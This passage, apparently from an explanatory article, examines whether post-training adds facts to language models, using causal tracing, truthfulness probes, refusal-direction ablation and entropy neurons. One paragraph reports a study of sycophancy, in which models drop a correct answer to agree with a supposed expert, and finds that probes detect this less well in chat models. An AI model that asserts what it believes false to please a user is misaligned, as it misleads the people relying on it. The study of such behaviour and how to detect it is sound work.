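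Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, but program length would also be a useful measure for factual recall. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about 10,000 invented places. If each place were equally likely to be in any of 100 countries, recording its country would take log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so the whole list would take about 66,000 bits, far more than a 4,358-bit program could supply. If a prompt that short raised a base model's accuracy on thousands of unrelated factual questions as much as post-training does, most of the facts must already have been in the model.

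### Tracing facts through the layers

Du and colleagues compared the activations of base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To find where a model stores facts, they used causal tracing, which works on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France." The procedure has three steps:

1. Have the model judge the true statement, and save its activations at every token and layer.
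2. Do the same with the false statement.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the saved one from the true statement.

If log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)] rises, moving the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE, that position carries information the model uses in its judgement. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of these positions.

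Across seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and post-trained Llama models had correlations of 0.979 to 0.998. The Mistral correlations were above 0.96, except for one of −0.08, where tracing couldn't work because the fine-tuned model called most false statements true. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training hardly affects where a model stores facts.

The correlations probably overstate the similarity. Tokens before the city's name can't affect the verdict in any model, because the two statements are identical up to there. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero. The shared zeros raise the correlation, but individual positions on the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even where the locations match, the content may differ, since a model could learn a false country for Seattle and store it in the same place.

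Du and colleagues then moved activations between models. Putting the base model's activations into the post-trained model nearly always changed its true-or-false verdict as expected, while the reverse often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations and also develops new ones. But a model can develop a new representation of a fact it already knew, and most of these statements were about things like the location of Paris, which the base model could already judge.

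### The truthfulness direction

The truthfulness direction is an estimate of how a model's activations differ between true and false statements. Du and colleagues computed it at one layer as

t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

For a new statement with activation h, σ(h · t) estimates the probability that the model represents it as true. A simple classifier of this kind is called a probe. Du and colleagues trained their probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

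On the fully post-trained Llama model, the base model's probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the post-trained model's probe. The researchers also tried to reverse the post-trained model's verdicts by adding each model's direction to its activations. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the post-trained model's direction scored 0.62 to 0.88.

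The method can detect change, because it gave a very different result for refusal. The post-trained Llama still refused 95% of harmful requests after the researchers removed the base model's refusal direction from it, but only 1% after they removed its own.

To study why post-trained models are more confident, they examined entropy neurons, which adjust how widely a model spreads its probability without changing which token is most likely. Of the ten they identified in each model, the base and post-trained versions shared eight to ten, with very similar weights, so a change in these neurons' weights doesn't explain the added confidence. They didn't compare how strongly the neurons activate, which could still differ. Huang and colleagues found that confidence in wrong answers grows in the late layers, but that doesn't identify the cause either.

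A model's answers can become more truthful, become less truthful or stay the same after post-training, even if its truthfulness direction is stable. A probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities correctly 81% of the time in the base model and 96% in the post-trained one, so the same direction can separate true from false statements more cleanly after training. Judging a supplied statement also differs from answering a question, because a model may represent a fact correctly and still assert something else, for instance to agree with a user.

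Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, studied that situation. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert favouring a particular answer, and collected the cases where the model switched to it. They tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could distinguish these cases from honest answers. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random pair of one honest answer and one switched answer, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The stability that Du and colleagues found therefore seems to hold for short factual statements, but not when a model gives up its answer to please someone.

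### What a probe may be tracking

A probe can also succeed by tracking something that usually accompanies truth, such as familiarity. "The otter is a mammal" combines words that often appear together, while "The giraffe is a crustacean" does not. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes on statements about animals scored a perfect 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 after its weights were replaced with random ones. This shows that the signal comes from training and not from the probe, but it doesn't separate truth from familiarity, because randomizing the weights removes the model's familiarity with word combinations as well as its knowledge of facts.

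The wording of the prompt also affects probe results. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one type of arithmetic statement generalised weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instruction. They reached 0.96 when the prompt included an instruction to assess truth. Running every checkpoint with every prompt is therefore as important for probes as for answers.

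A probe can transfer from one model to another even if the underlying representation has changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes safety probes that worked about as well on instruction-tuned models as on their base models, although the underlying direction had rotated. Du and colleagues partly avoid this problem because they also compared the truthfulness directions directly and found them very similar.

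### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

To claim that post-training added knowledge, a researcher would need facts that the base model shows no sign of knowing. Under varied prompts and repeated sampling, the base model should do no better than guessing, and a probe on its activations should fail to distinguish the true statements from equally familiar false ones. After post-training, the probe should succeed and the model should assert the facts, in wordings absent from the training data. A control copy, trained on similar data without those facts, should still fail. Events after the cutoff date suit this test, but the base model still needs checking, as the copy that answered 32% of questions about such events shows.

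To show that post-training made a model better at using facts it already represented, a researcher needs evidence that the base model represented the right answer while giving a wrong one. Suppose post-training corrects 100 answers. For each question, the researcher pairs the right answer with the base model's wrong one, and a probe on the base model's activations ranks the right answer higher in 80 pairs. A probe with no information would do so in about 50. If the probe detects the fact in x cases and guesses in the others, then x + (100 − x) / 2 = 80, so x is 60. The base model would then have already represented about 60 of the corrected facts. The other 40 could be new, or the probe could have missed them. Familiarity is less likely than usual to explain the probe's rankings, because the base model preferred the wrong answers, which were therefore probably more familiar.

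The probe result alone wouldn't show that the base model could have used those 60 facts. The researcher could test this by replacing a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices, as the Qwen team did, and checking whether the base model then gives the right answers. All the replacements would have to come before the answer, because a token from the answer could supply the missing fact.
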